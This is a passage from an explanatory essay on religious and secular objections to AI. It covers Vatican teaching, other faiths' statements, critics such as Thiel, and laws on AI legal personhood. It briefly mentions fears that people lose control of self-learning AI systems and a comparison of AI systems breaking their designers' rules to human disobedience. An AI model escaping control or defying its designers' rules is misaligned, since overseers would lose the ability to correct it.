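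Seven proposals, most of them American or British, are too few to establish a general pattern. They are also famous cases, and knowing the outcome makes it easier to see which conditions mattered. Germany is a clear exception to the tendency to reject bans that would hold back science. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids research that destroys embryos at any stage, and German legislators accepted the loss to science that British legislators refused.

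## What does the Catholic Church object to in advanced AI, and what does it ask for?

In the biotechnology disputes, the Catholic Church judged techniques one at a time. It accepted gene therapy on a patient's own cells in principle but rejected genetic changes that descendants would inherit. It has taken a similar approach to AI in three main texts between 2020 and 2026, the last of which is an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV.

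### From the Rome Call to the encyclical

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry also signed, according to Rome Call's *The call*. The Vatican (2020) had explained beforehand that the document was a set of shared commitments and "not an official text of the Academy", so a company could sign without accepting Catholic doctrine. The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) never mentions God and takes its account of human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

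The Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Few companies would refuse to endorse them, partly because they are so general. The principle that AI systems "must be able to work reliably", for example, sets no limit on how often a product may fail. Two other passages are more specific, requiring that people know when they are interacting with a machine and that AI systems be able to give individuals information about the logic behind decisions. But the signatories named nobody to check whether they kept their commitments.

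In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a 117-paragraph note approved by Pope Francis. Unlike the Rome Call, it argues openly from Catholic theology. Much of it is about what human intelligence is and who is responsible for what machines do.

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis that year, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching that carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a social upheaval on the same scale as industrialization. He released the encyclical on 25 May. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a commentary of the same title, reports that the day after signing the encyclical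 he set up a commission on AI with members from seven Vatican institutions.

### The argument

Leo's argument begins with the Tower of Babel. In the Book of Genesis, people who all speak one language set out to build a tower that reaches heaven and to make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their speech. The story can serve as a warning against pride, or against a single project so powerful that everybody has to join it, but neither reading makes the building technology itself sinful.

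The encyclical then takes up themes from *Antiqua et nova*, which the Vatican had published sixteen months earlier. One is what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. *Antiqua et nova* objects in paragraph 54 that people who think this way often set human dignity aside for efficiency. For instance, a welfare office might judge its software only by how many claims it processes an hour, and treat a family wrongly refused help as part of an acceptable error rate.

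The Vatican accepts that people can use AI for good or bad ends, but denies that this makes it a morally neutral tool. It argues in paragraph 41 that technological products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients by how many more years they are likely to work. A nurse may use it with the best intentions, but the ranking still reflects its designers' decision about whose lives matter more. Regulators who followed this argument would have to examine how companies design AI as well as what customers do with it.

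The Vatican's account of what machines lack begins with an objection to how the word "intelligence" is used. Computer scientists have often defined intelligence by results, as in the Turing test, where a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human being's. *Antiqua et nova* concedes that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images. But in the Catholic view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, a life history, relationships, a conscience and a desire for truth. Paragraph 35 therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

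The Vatican has a practical reason to care how people define intelligence. If they come to equate it with performing tasks, they may also come to value one another by the tasks they can perform. That standard would rank a chatbot above an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person. Paragraph 34 states that all three have the same dignity as anyone else, because God made them in his image.

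Some of this account depends on beliefs that many people do not share. The Vatican attributes free will and the intellect's highest powers to the soul, which no experiment can detect. The account also doesn't make entirely clear which of AI's limits are permanent. The Vatican says in paragraph 61 that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, but in paragraph 32 it says only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. Engineers might one day build a machine whose moral judgements nobody could tell from a wise person's. The Vatican would presumably answer that the machine was only imitating judgement, but an unbeliever would have little reason to agree.

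The argument about responsibility is stronger because it doesn't require belief in the soul. The Vatican holds in paragraph 39 that only a human being can be a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Even a reader who rejects the theology can see that jailing a program would serve no purpose and that a program has no money to compensate its victims. The Vatican adds in paragraph 44 that neural networks make it difficult to trace how a system reached a result, and so to establish who is to blame. It concludes that humans must bear final responsibility for every decision they make using AI.

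The last theme is concentrated power. Paragraph 53 warns that a few companies control the main applications of AI and could use them to manipulate consciences and elections. Leo returned to the subject in August 2026, when he told a group of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leo also saw a risk of "economic colonialism".

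### Which prerogative is at stake?

The Church makes three of the four objections that people express by saying that AI usurps a prerogative, all except the objection to wrongful creation. *Antiqua et nova* treats technology as work done with God, and its final paragraph calls technological progress part of God's plan for creation. Paragraph 110 asks people to evaluate "individual applications of AI in particular contexts". The Vatican also uses AI itself, which suggests that it does not think making AI is wrong. Leo told journalists in September 2026 that he had formed his commission initially to coordinate how Vatican City uses the technology and to study its risks and benefits (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026).

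In paragraph 106, the Vatican warns people against worshipping AI. It quotes the Book of Wisdom on the maker of idols, who is mortal, so that "what he makes with lawless hands is dead". Taken alone, the verse could be read as a condemnation of the engineer, but the Vatican acknowledges in the same paragraph that AI can serve humanity. The verse also points to a deeper reason why the Church does not object to AI as wrongful creation. Like Vinay Samuel, the Vatican believes that engineers cannot make a person, so it has no need to forbid them to.

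The Church also objects to some applications of AI even when the people using them mean well. Paragraph 103 of *Antiqua et nova* calls for a clear stand against technologies that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". The Vatican would want to prohibit an autonomous weapon, for example, even if a government deployed it to defend a hospital. The document does not put artificial general intelligence in this category. It describes such a system as hypothetical, reports that some people hope for it and others fear it, and does not forbid anyone to build it. The nearest thing to an objection is the worry in paragraph 45 that people may lose control of systems as those systems learn more independently.

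The Church objects mainly to letting machines make decisions that people should make. Pope Leo XIV told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences on 28 August 2026 that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (Hale, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*). *Antiqua et nova* gives a reason for this objection that would still hold if the software improved. Paragraph 94 quotes Pope Francis, who feared that algorithms would exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. For example, a parole board can decide to take a chance on a prisoner even when a highly accurate program predicts, from what similar people did in the past, that he will reoffend.

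Human officials can be merciless too, and a law requiring that a person decide does not make that person merciful. The argument shows that something may be lost when a machine decides, but a prisoner facing a harsh or prejudiced board might reasonably prefer the machine.

The Church does not object to all delegation to AI. According to paragraph 46, people who follow an AI system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated, which implies that they may sometimes delegate it. Leo was stricter in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him as saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", and he gave target lists and border-control databases as examples of the danger.

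Leo then made a weaker request, that there must always be "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions to use force and of decisions about a person's life or freedom. An officer who personally decides whether to detain each traveller delegates nothing, while an officer who monitors software as it detains people, and can cancel any of its choices, oversees the software's decisions. A legislature that wanted to follow Leo would have to choose between these two arrangements, and the second is much cheaper.

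The Vatican makes the complaint about wrongful authority in its writing on powerful companies, but its remedy differs from Émile Torres's demand for the people's consent. The Vatican relies on subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, so in paragraph 110 it gives families, civil society, companies, governments and international organisations each a part in responding to AI. A national vote in favour of the companies would not satisfy this principle if families and local communities had no say of their own.

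The Church states its objection to idolatry most fully in paragraph 105 of *Antiqua et Nova*. The Vatican warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak or at least appear to. It adds that people who treat AI as a greater being are really worshipping humanity, since humans made AI and trained it on human writing. These people end up enslaved to their own work. The objection clearly applies to Anthony Levandowski's church, but it also applies to a lonely person who looks to a chatbot for meaning.

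### What the Church asks for

The Church makes its practical demands in several texts and addresses most of them to governments and companies in general. The table sorts the main demands by how many of the four parts of a testable rule they supply: the act, the marker, the party the rule binds and the body that checks compliance. The criteria are lenient, so "appropriate regulators" counts as a checking body.

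| Demand | Source | Parts supplied | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI surveillance to exploit people or restrict their freedom | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 93 | Act, party, body | 3 |
| Make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine | Rome Call | Act, marker | 2 |
| Check AI-generated content before sharing it | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 89 | Act, party | 2 |
| Prohibit the use of autonomous weapons | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 100 | Act | 1 |
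| Keep decisions on life, freedom and force under human oversight | Leo's October speech, in Catholic Culture | Act | 1 |
| Explain the logic of automated decisions to individuals | Rome Call | Act | 1 |
| Hold all legal entities accountable for their use of AI | *Antiqua et nova*, paragraph 46 | Party | 1 |
| Create effective international institutions | Leo's October speech, in Catholic Culture | Body | 1 |

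None of the demands has all four parts, and the marker is missing most often. The demand about surveillance comes closest to a complete rule, but it depends on the aim of the surveillance, a weakness it shares with the Oviedo Convention's rule on germline changes. Cameras at a protest would look the same whether police were filming to protect the marchers or to intimidate them.

A legislature could more easily turn the demand for disclosure into law. A tester can check whether a chatbot displays a notice that it is a machine, so lawmakers would only have to decide which company must display the notice and which agency should do the testing. *Antiqua et nova* supports the same rule in paragraph 62, which states that people should never misrepresent AI as a person and that doing so for fraud is a grave ethical violation. The Vatican is especially concerned about children, who might learn from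 chatbots to treat teachers as dispensers of information.

The demand about weapons covers a clearly defined act, but someone on the ground cannot tell whether a drone or its operator chose the target. An inspector would need the weapon's internal records to apply the rule.

In his speech, Leo also argued that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The table omits this point because he framed it as a warning, but a legislature could act on it by refusing to register AI systems as legal persons.

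### Has the pope called for a pause?

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September 2026. In the middle of that month, Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that the Pope had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". The Pope's two best-known statements since then stop short of asking for one.

On 28 September, flying home from France, Pope Leo told journalists that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. But he wanted people to take the experts' concerns seriously and did not consider them "fake news". *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) quotes his warning that "we can't just sit back". According to The Dialog, he said the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study to keep AI from ever reaching a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He was "relatively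 optimistic" that this was possible.

These remarks give more weight to catastrophe than the Vatican did in January 2025. *Antiqua et nova* said the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival deserved serious attention, but paragraph 102 called misuse by malicious people "more immediate and pressing". The risk of misuse is a reason to control who has access to AI, but if AI itself could threaten humanity, developers would also have to keep control of what they build.

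The speech of 30 October was a natural occasion to ask for a pause. Leo was addressing a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, took part, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Leo offered the scientists five considerations:

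- The future of AI is not predetermined.
- Machines are tools, not persons.
- Certain decisions must never be delegated.
- AI must serve the common good.
- The world now needs institutions that can put known ethical principles into practice.

None of the five is a pause, though two of them would help someone who wanted one. If the future of AI is not predetermined, companies cannot defend what they are doing by claiming that nobody could stop it. A pause would also need an international body to verify it, because each country would want assurance that its rivals had stopped too. In these statements, Leo says people should refuse some applications outright and build institutions to govern the rest. He leaves any later decision on a pause to those institutions.

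### Too vague, or too gloomy?

This teaching is easy to criticize as vague. Terms such as "human dignity" and "the common good" appear throughout *Antiqua et nova*, and a company that sells surveillance software could claim to serve both. The note's standard for judging AI, in paragraph 42, is whether an application respects the dignity of every person and increases the expression of that dignity. Two honest inspectors could apply that standard to the same product and disagree.

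The Vatican can reasonably reply that it is not a legislature and that, under the principle of subsidiarity, it should leave details to people who know the technology and the place where people will use it. Paragraph 110 also notes that people cannot always predict a technology's effects from the start, so a precise rule written in Rome in 2025 might already be out of date. In his fifth consideration, Leo also argues that people already know many of the right principles but lack institutions to apply them. The 1980 letter to President Carter, which a Catholic bishop signed, was no more precise, yet within months it prompted an existing presidential commission to study genetic engineering.

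The reply works less well where the Church claims that something must never happen. Someone who asks for wise regulation can leave the details to others, but people cannot obey an absolute prohibition like "certain decisions must never be delegated" until somebody tells them which decisions it covers. Listing life, freedom and the use of force partly answers this. Those categories would certainly include an air strike and a prison sentence, but it is unclear whether they would include a car that brakes by itself or a program that decides which emergency call to answer first.

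Others complain that the Church sees too little good in AI. One example is the Ayn Rand Institute's podcast about the encyclical, which has a title referring to a "screed against human intelligence". The charge is unfair to Vatican teaching in general. *Antiqua et nova* expresses gratitude that technology has remedied "countless evils", and hope that AI will improve farming and education, forecast extreme weather and help relief workers. It also notes that AI uses a great deal of energy and water, which enthusiasts often leave out.

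A better version of the complaint is that the Vatican does not consider the harm of refusing AI. If software made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors in deciding which patients need urgent surgery, more patients would die if only doctors were allowed to decide. The Vatican answers in paragraph 54 that nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency. That settles the matter only if letting the software decide violates the patient's dignity, and a patient who wants to live might not think it does. The Church requires human oversight, which leaves room for a compromise in which the software ranks the patients and a doctor can overrule it. But a patient may die each time the doctor wrongly overrules the software, and the Vatican has not explained how many such deaths would be too many.

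## Who else raises the objection to AI, and who rejects it?

In 1950, before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence", the British mathematician Alan Turing answered the charge that building thinking machines usurps God's power. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) considers a "theological objection" to the idea that machines could think, which holds that thinking is the work of an immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines.

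Turing replied that this limits an all-powerful God, who could give a soul to an elephant, along with a better brain to serve it. God could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built one would be no more guilty of usurping his power to create souls than parents are when they have children, since both would be "instruments of His will".

Turing's reply answers the objection of wrongful creation well, because it leaves God with the power that the engineers are supposed to be taking. But in Genesis, God tells human beings to have children, not to build minds, and Gilbert Meilaender's distinction between begetting and making would also separate the two. *God, souls, and Turing*, a later paper, argues that the theological objection is stronger than Turing thought. Turing's reply also creates a difficulty for lawmakers, because if God may give a soul to a machine, no inspector could tell whether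 he had done so.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to making the charge himself. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that an inventor who builds a machine to play games against has "arrogated to himself the function of a limited creator". One of his examples was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with experience and learned to beat Samuel. Wiener compared this kind of game to the Book of Job, where God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures, over a man's soul. If God is all-powerful, the contest is a sham, but if it is real, a creator can lose to something he made.

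Wiener's practical concern was delegation, and he did not ask inventors to stop. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned against expecting a life of ease, "waited upon by our robot slaves". His advice, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave the rest to the computer. Like Pope Leo's statement that certain decisions must never be delegated, this advice does not specify what to reserve for people, so someone still has to list those things.

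### Protestants and other Christians

In June 2023, delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It states that only God can create life and that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". Such resolutions express the delegates' opinion but do not bind any congregation.

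If nobody can take God's power, then the authority AI threatens is that of humans. The 2019 *Evangelical Statement of Principles*, an initiative of the convention's ethics commission, raised the same objection to delegation that Governor Wes Moore made in 2026. Its signers denied that technology should ever "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God entrusted to humanity alone, a passage quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Evangelicals Flip Out Over Medical AI*. But the 2023 resolution asked leaders only to regulate and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment", and an inspector could not check whether they had done so.

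The national convention did not return to the subject in 2026. The Baptist Record's *America 250, immigration, assisted suicide among issues addressed in SBC resolutions* (2026) summarises 11 resolutions from its June meeting, none of them devoted to AI. Alabama's Baptists took up the subject in November. *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) reports their resolution that nobody should fear AI as a competitor to God or trust it as a replacement for God or for human wisdom, which combines the objections to idolatry and delegation. They also urged elected leaders to make sure that the pace of development does not undermine people's "ability to understand, test, and govern these systems". A legislature could turn that into a rule that no company may release a model until a named body has tested it. The rule would need a narrower definition of AI than the Baptists' own, which covers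 any machine-based system that generates predictions or recommendations, including a spam filter.

In an open letter in May 2025, evangelical leaders told President Trump that America must win the AI race but should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). Their objection is mainly about control, so they might accept such a machine if somebody knew how to control it. Ted Peters, the theologian who reserves only creation from nothing for God, signed the letter. Like the religious leaders who wrote to President Carter in 1980, the signers asked for a wider range of advisers, in this case a council that would include people of faith.

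Other letters made more specific requests. In June 2025 Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders, opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals, a coalition member, wrote in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* that people, not machines, are made in God's image, and urged lawmakers to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Anyone could check whether lawmakers had removed it, but the request only left states free to regulate and did not tell them how. In April 2026 twenty religious leaders wrote to Congress that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, *Faith leaders urge Congress limit AI weapons*, 2026). In December more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders opposed legal personhood for AI (WORLD, *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood*, 2026).

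Few Christian writers ask for a ban on creating artificial minds. The British writer Chris Goswami comes closest. He compares superintelligence to the Tower of Babel, and wants people to embrace AI built for narrow tasks but refuse artificial general intelligence "or any attempt to create conscious machines". He asks for regulation and an international agreement to achieve this. He objects both because he thinks creating such minds is wrong and because he fears extinction. The British scientists and ministers interviewed for Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* in September 2026 agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer. One of them, Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that called for caution just as their share prices looked shaky.

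*Image and Artifact*, a 2026 evangelical statement, explicitly rejects the objection that building AI is wrongful creation. It treats building AI as lawful "sub-creation", in which people rearrange what God has made, and denies that any technical process could produce a soul. The danger it describes is idolatry, because people may treat a machine as a god even though it cannot become one. The statement prescribes no detailed legislation. Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, raised concerns about both idolatry and wrongful authority in a 2025 speech in Istanbul. Jones reports that Gong wanted religious groups to help people understand that AI "is not and cannot be God", and that he objected to a small group of developers setting its moral compass.

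Indian evangelicals have concentrated on conscience. Vijayesh Lal, the general secretary of the Evangelical Fellowship of India, argues in Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised* (2026) that generative AI reflects our faults because we made it in our image. He adds that nobody can outsource the conscience, judgement and accountability that people have before God. This objection to delegation is addressed to each believer, and a law could do little to help. Christian Daily International reports that at the fellowship's webinar that October, Vinay Samuel compared AI systems that break their designers' rules to the human disobedience described in the Bible. The comparison puts the designers in God's place, which is awkward for anyone worried about people playing God.

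Some preachers connect AI with the end of the world. Jones, whose essay an Adventist church website republished, expects persuasive AI to resemble the figures of apocalyptic prophecy more than the golden calf. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who warned that "AI wants to be God", began his sermon with the Book of Revelation. He told Higgins that in about 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. His warning is closest to the charge of idolatry, and he did not ask for a rule. Believers who think God has foretold these events may not expect a regulator to prevent them, although Jones does ask for licensing and liability.

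### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist views

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure, usually of clay, that a holy man brings to life with sacred words. In a story in the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The best-known version credits Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague with a golem, though *Image and Artifact* notes that this tale is largely a nineteenth-century invention. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) argues that such stories served to establish the rabbis' sacred power, so making a golem was an achievement rather than a theft from God.

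In the 1960s Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, named an Israeli computer "Golem Aleph" (Golem number one). The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* recounts his speech at its dedication, where he retold the legend of Rabbi Loew, whose power to make a golem came ultimately from God. In many versions the golem escapes its maker's control, so the legend warns more about losing control of a creation than about making one. Rabbi Zeira tested for a golem by speaking to it to see whether it could answer, but every chatbot would now pass that test. Judaism has no central authority that could set a new test or decide for all Jews whether to oppose AI.

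Islam as a whole has no central authority either, and Muslims may decline to follow a scholar's opinion. Muslims could base an objection to wrongful creation on a well-known saying attributed to Muhammad, that on the Day of Judgement God will order image-makers to breathe life into what they made, and they will fail. But the Qur'an also describes human beings as God's deputies on earth, which many Muslims understand as a responsibility to use the earth and care for it. Some Muslim leaders have made requests much like those of Christians. Muslim and Jewish representatives signed the Rome Call in January 2023, and Jones reports that a coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders in Nigeria is campaigning on ideas similar to Gong's.

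Hinduism has many schools, and Hindus often worship through images that people have made and priests have consecrated. They so have less reason to condemn a made object just because someone honours it. At the festival of Ayudha Puja, many Hindus bless their tools, now including computers. Geraci mentions robots that chant mantras and wave camphor fires, though they do so only because someone programmed them to. Vedic Science's *Computerized Gods* does make the idolatry objection, calling the computer a fitting idol for people who think they understand something only once they have reduced it to a mechanical process. However, a single essay is weak evidence of what Hindus in general believe.

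Buddhists do not believe in a creator god who reserves the making of minds for himself, so the strict form of the wrongful creation objection does not apply. They are more likely to ask whether a technology increases suffering, greed or delusion. That concern could justify strict rules on chatbots designed to keep lonely people talking, but it would not forbid artificial minds in principle. One group, Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI, has taken up the subject. Geraci notes that Shinto rituals accompanied the arrival of industrial robots in Japan in the 1980s.

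### The same complaints without God

Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who used to work at Google, makes the complaint about wrongful authority in secular terms. Goswami quotes him saying "we did not consent" to half a dozen people making world-changing decisions for everyone. Émile Torres makes much the same complaint. Public approval through a fair procedure would presumably satisfy them both.

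Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to delegating certain tasks to computers. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, including those that require respect, understanding and love. His examples included judging and psychotherapy, and a legislature could turn them into a rule by requiring a licensed person to do both jobs.

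His argument is more convincing about judges than about therapists. A court's sentence has authority partly because a fellow citizen is accountable for it, but someone who cannot afford a human therapist may be choosing between a machine and no help. Like the Vatican, secular critics who want to reserve a decision for humans therefore have to justify what some people will lose.

### Godlike machines in the developers' own words

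Ben Bayer complained that Peggy Noonan had no evidence that AI developers unconsciously want to be God. But some developers have consciously used religious language. Elon Musk said in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Anthony Levandowski, who founded the church of AI, told *Wired* in November 2017 that what engineers were going to create "will effectively be a god". He explained that he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god that makes lightning.

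Jones quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who spoke in 2023 of "a magical intelligence in the sky" and said AI could mean "lights out for all of us". He also quotes Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur best known for trying to avoid ageing, as saying "We will create God in our own image." Believers would easily recognise this as a reversal of the verse in Genesis that says God created humans in his image.

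Geraci's theory is that this language comes from Christian apocalyptic teaching. He uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief that computing will soon bring a complete break in history, after which people will upload their minds into machines and live forever. In his account, believers in this future, such as the engineer Ray Kurzweil, borrowed its outline from that teaching, often without noticing. If he is right, it isn't surprising that Christians regard this belief as a rival religion. *Image and Artifact* calls the hope of uploading minds "a parody of the gospel".

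The quotations show that some prominent people describe their work in religious terms, but not that most engineers do. Critics have picked the most striking remarks from more than a decade of interviews, and Musk's remark was a warning. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026), the theologian Charles Camosy writes that many people at AI laboratories share the Catholic Church's pro-human vision. Altman himself warned against giving AI religious authority in October 2026. The quotations support the charge of idolatry against particular speakers, but not the charge of wrongful delegation, which depends on what companies let their systems decide.

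### Believers and others who reject the charge

Many believers see AI as something to use. Laryea reports in *AI Is an evangelistic opportunity but Christians must shape its future* that speakers at the Missional AI Summit in London in July 2026 called AI a new opportunity for evangelism and urged Christians to shape it before people with "very different values" do. Steele Billings, the president of Gloo AI, also argues in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026) that Christians cannot just watch, though his company sells AI to churches. These believers can accept that people could worship a machine, but like supporters of co-creation in the gene-splicing debates, they think the right response to a powerful tool is to use it well.

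Geraci goes further and reverses the accusation, criticising Southern Baptists for denying in advance that any machine could have dignity. He compares their refusal to the way colonial powers treated the people they ruled. He thinks that if engineers ever build a machine equal to a human being, it will take an interest in religion and ask to join religious communities, and that believers should welcome it. His moral point is reasonable if such a machine exists, since turning away a person because of what they are made of would be seriously wrong. But a request to join a church would be poor evidence of personhood. Developers train language models on human writing, including sermons and prayers, so a model could produce a moving request whether or not it was a person.

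Some secular defenders of AI say that delaying it is the real wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people "is a form of murder". He asks for no restrictions. His argument is a fair challenge to anyone who would ban medical AI, but calling it murder assumes that the benefits are certain and that the same AI would not kill anyone. His argument also does not address the objection to delegation. Richard Sutton, a prominent computer scientist, rejects the human prerogative more directly. Jones describes him as open to a "successor species" replacing humanity.

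### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a religious argument against restraint. He made it in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 and in a series of private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. In Christian prophecy the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ before the end of the world, and Thiel pictures him as the ruler of a single world state. Thiel argues that the Antichrist would gain this power by talking constantly about Armageddon, because people frightened of nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI would accept a world government in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In his lectures Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg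 and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

Thiel makes the complaint about wrongful authority, but he directs it at the regulators. He has found a real difficulty with a worldwide halt to superintelligence. Enforcing one would require a body that could inspect data centres in every country, and that body could abuse its power. People can fear a world tyranny for this reason without believing in prophecy.

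But the argument is much weaker against ordinary regulation. A state does not bring world government closer by requiring a person to approve loan refusals. Even worldwide limits have not needed a world government so far. Goswami points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, and governments agreed to both without giving up their independence. Companies that build superintelligence could also concentrate power. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the surveillance and military technology he invests in might be just what an Antichrist would want, and Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that.

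## Has the objection produced rules against treating AI as a person?

In law, a person is anything, human or not, that can hold rights and duties. Suppose two sisters register their bakery as a limited company. The company, not the sisters, rents the shop, owns the ovens and owes money to the flour supplier. If a customer breaks a tooth on a loaf and sues, the company pays. If it can't, the sisters lose what they invested but usually keep their houses. Legislators gave companies legal personhood because it is useful, but withheld other rights, such as voting.

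A legislature could therefore deny that an AI system has anything like human worth and still let an AI-run company own property and be sued. AI agents already do much of the work of running a business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna has set prices and hired employees since April 2026. Luna owns nothing, and the people or company behind the shop answer for its mistakes. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, an AI's signature may bind a company if the AI had actual or apparent authority to sign, which is the same test used for a human officer.

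Delaware law does not clearly allow a business to put software formally in charge. It requires a corporation's directors to be human beings. The manager of a limited liability company may be another company, but it has to be a "person" of some kind.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people whom robots injure. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Parliament worried that a robot that learns might hurt someone in a way neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

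More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote to the European Commission in April 2018 to oppose giving robots legal personality. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being could claim human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay, while a robot with the status of a company would still need people to represent and direct it. They also thought that science fiction had led people to overrate robots. None of these arguments depends on religious belief. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, so no ban was needed.

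### States that have said no

Three American states have enacted bans on legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded the same four things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather or astronomical objects, among other things.

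These lists suggest that legislators were thinking mostly about nature. Campaigners in several countries had been seeking legal rights for rivers and animals, and New Zealand had recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017. A legislator who wanted to block such rights could easily add AI to the list, because no AI system had ever been a legal person. It was just as easy for Congress to exclude patents on human organisms.

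Religious leaders made the objection before the three laws did. The evangelical statement of 2019 denied that technology should be assigned human "identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". About 65 prominent evangelicals initially endorsed it, including the president of the Southern Baptist Convention (Christianity Today, 2019). This timing is weak evidence that the statement influenced the laws, and their wording does not obviously draw on it.

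Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, dealt only with AI. The original version would have declared AI systems "nonsentient entities" and barred them from having legal personhood, marrying, owning property or managing a company. It would also have held people responsible for harm their AI systems cause.

### Delaware's AI companies

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are registered in Delaware, and the state wants to keep its lead in company law. *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, which the governor signed on 23 July 2025, directed the state's AI commission to work with the secretary of state on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses are exempt from some rules. State senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states".

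The resolution is the only part of the plan that has become law. The rest is in a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, according to Quinn.

| Measure | Date | What it does about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
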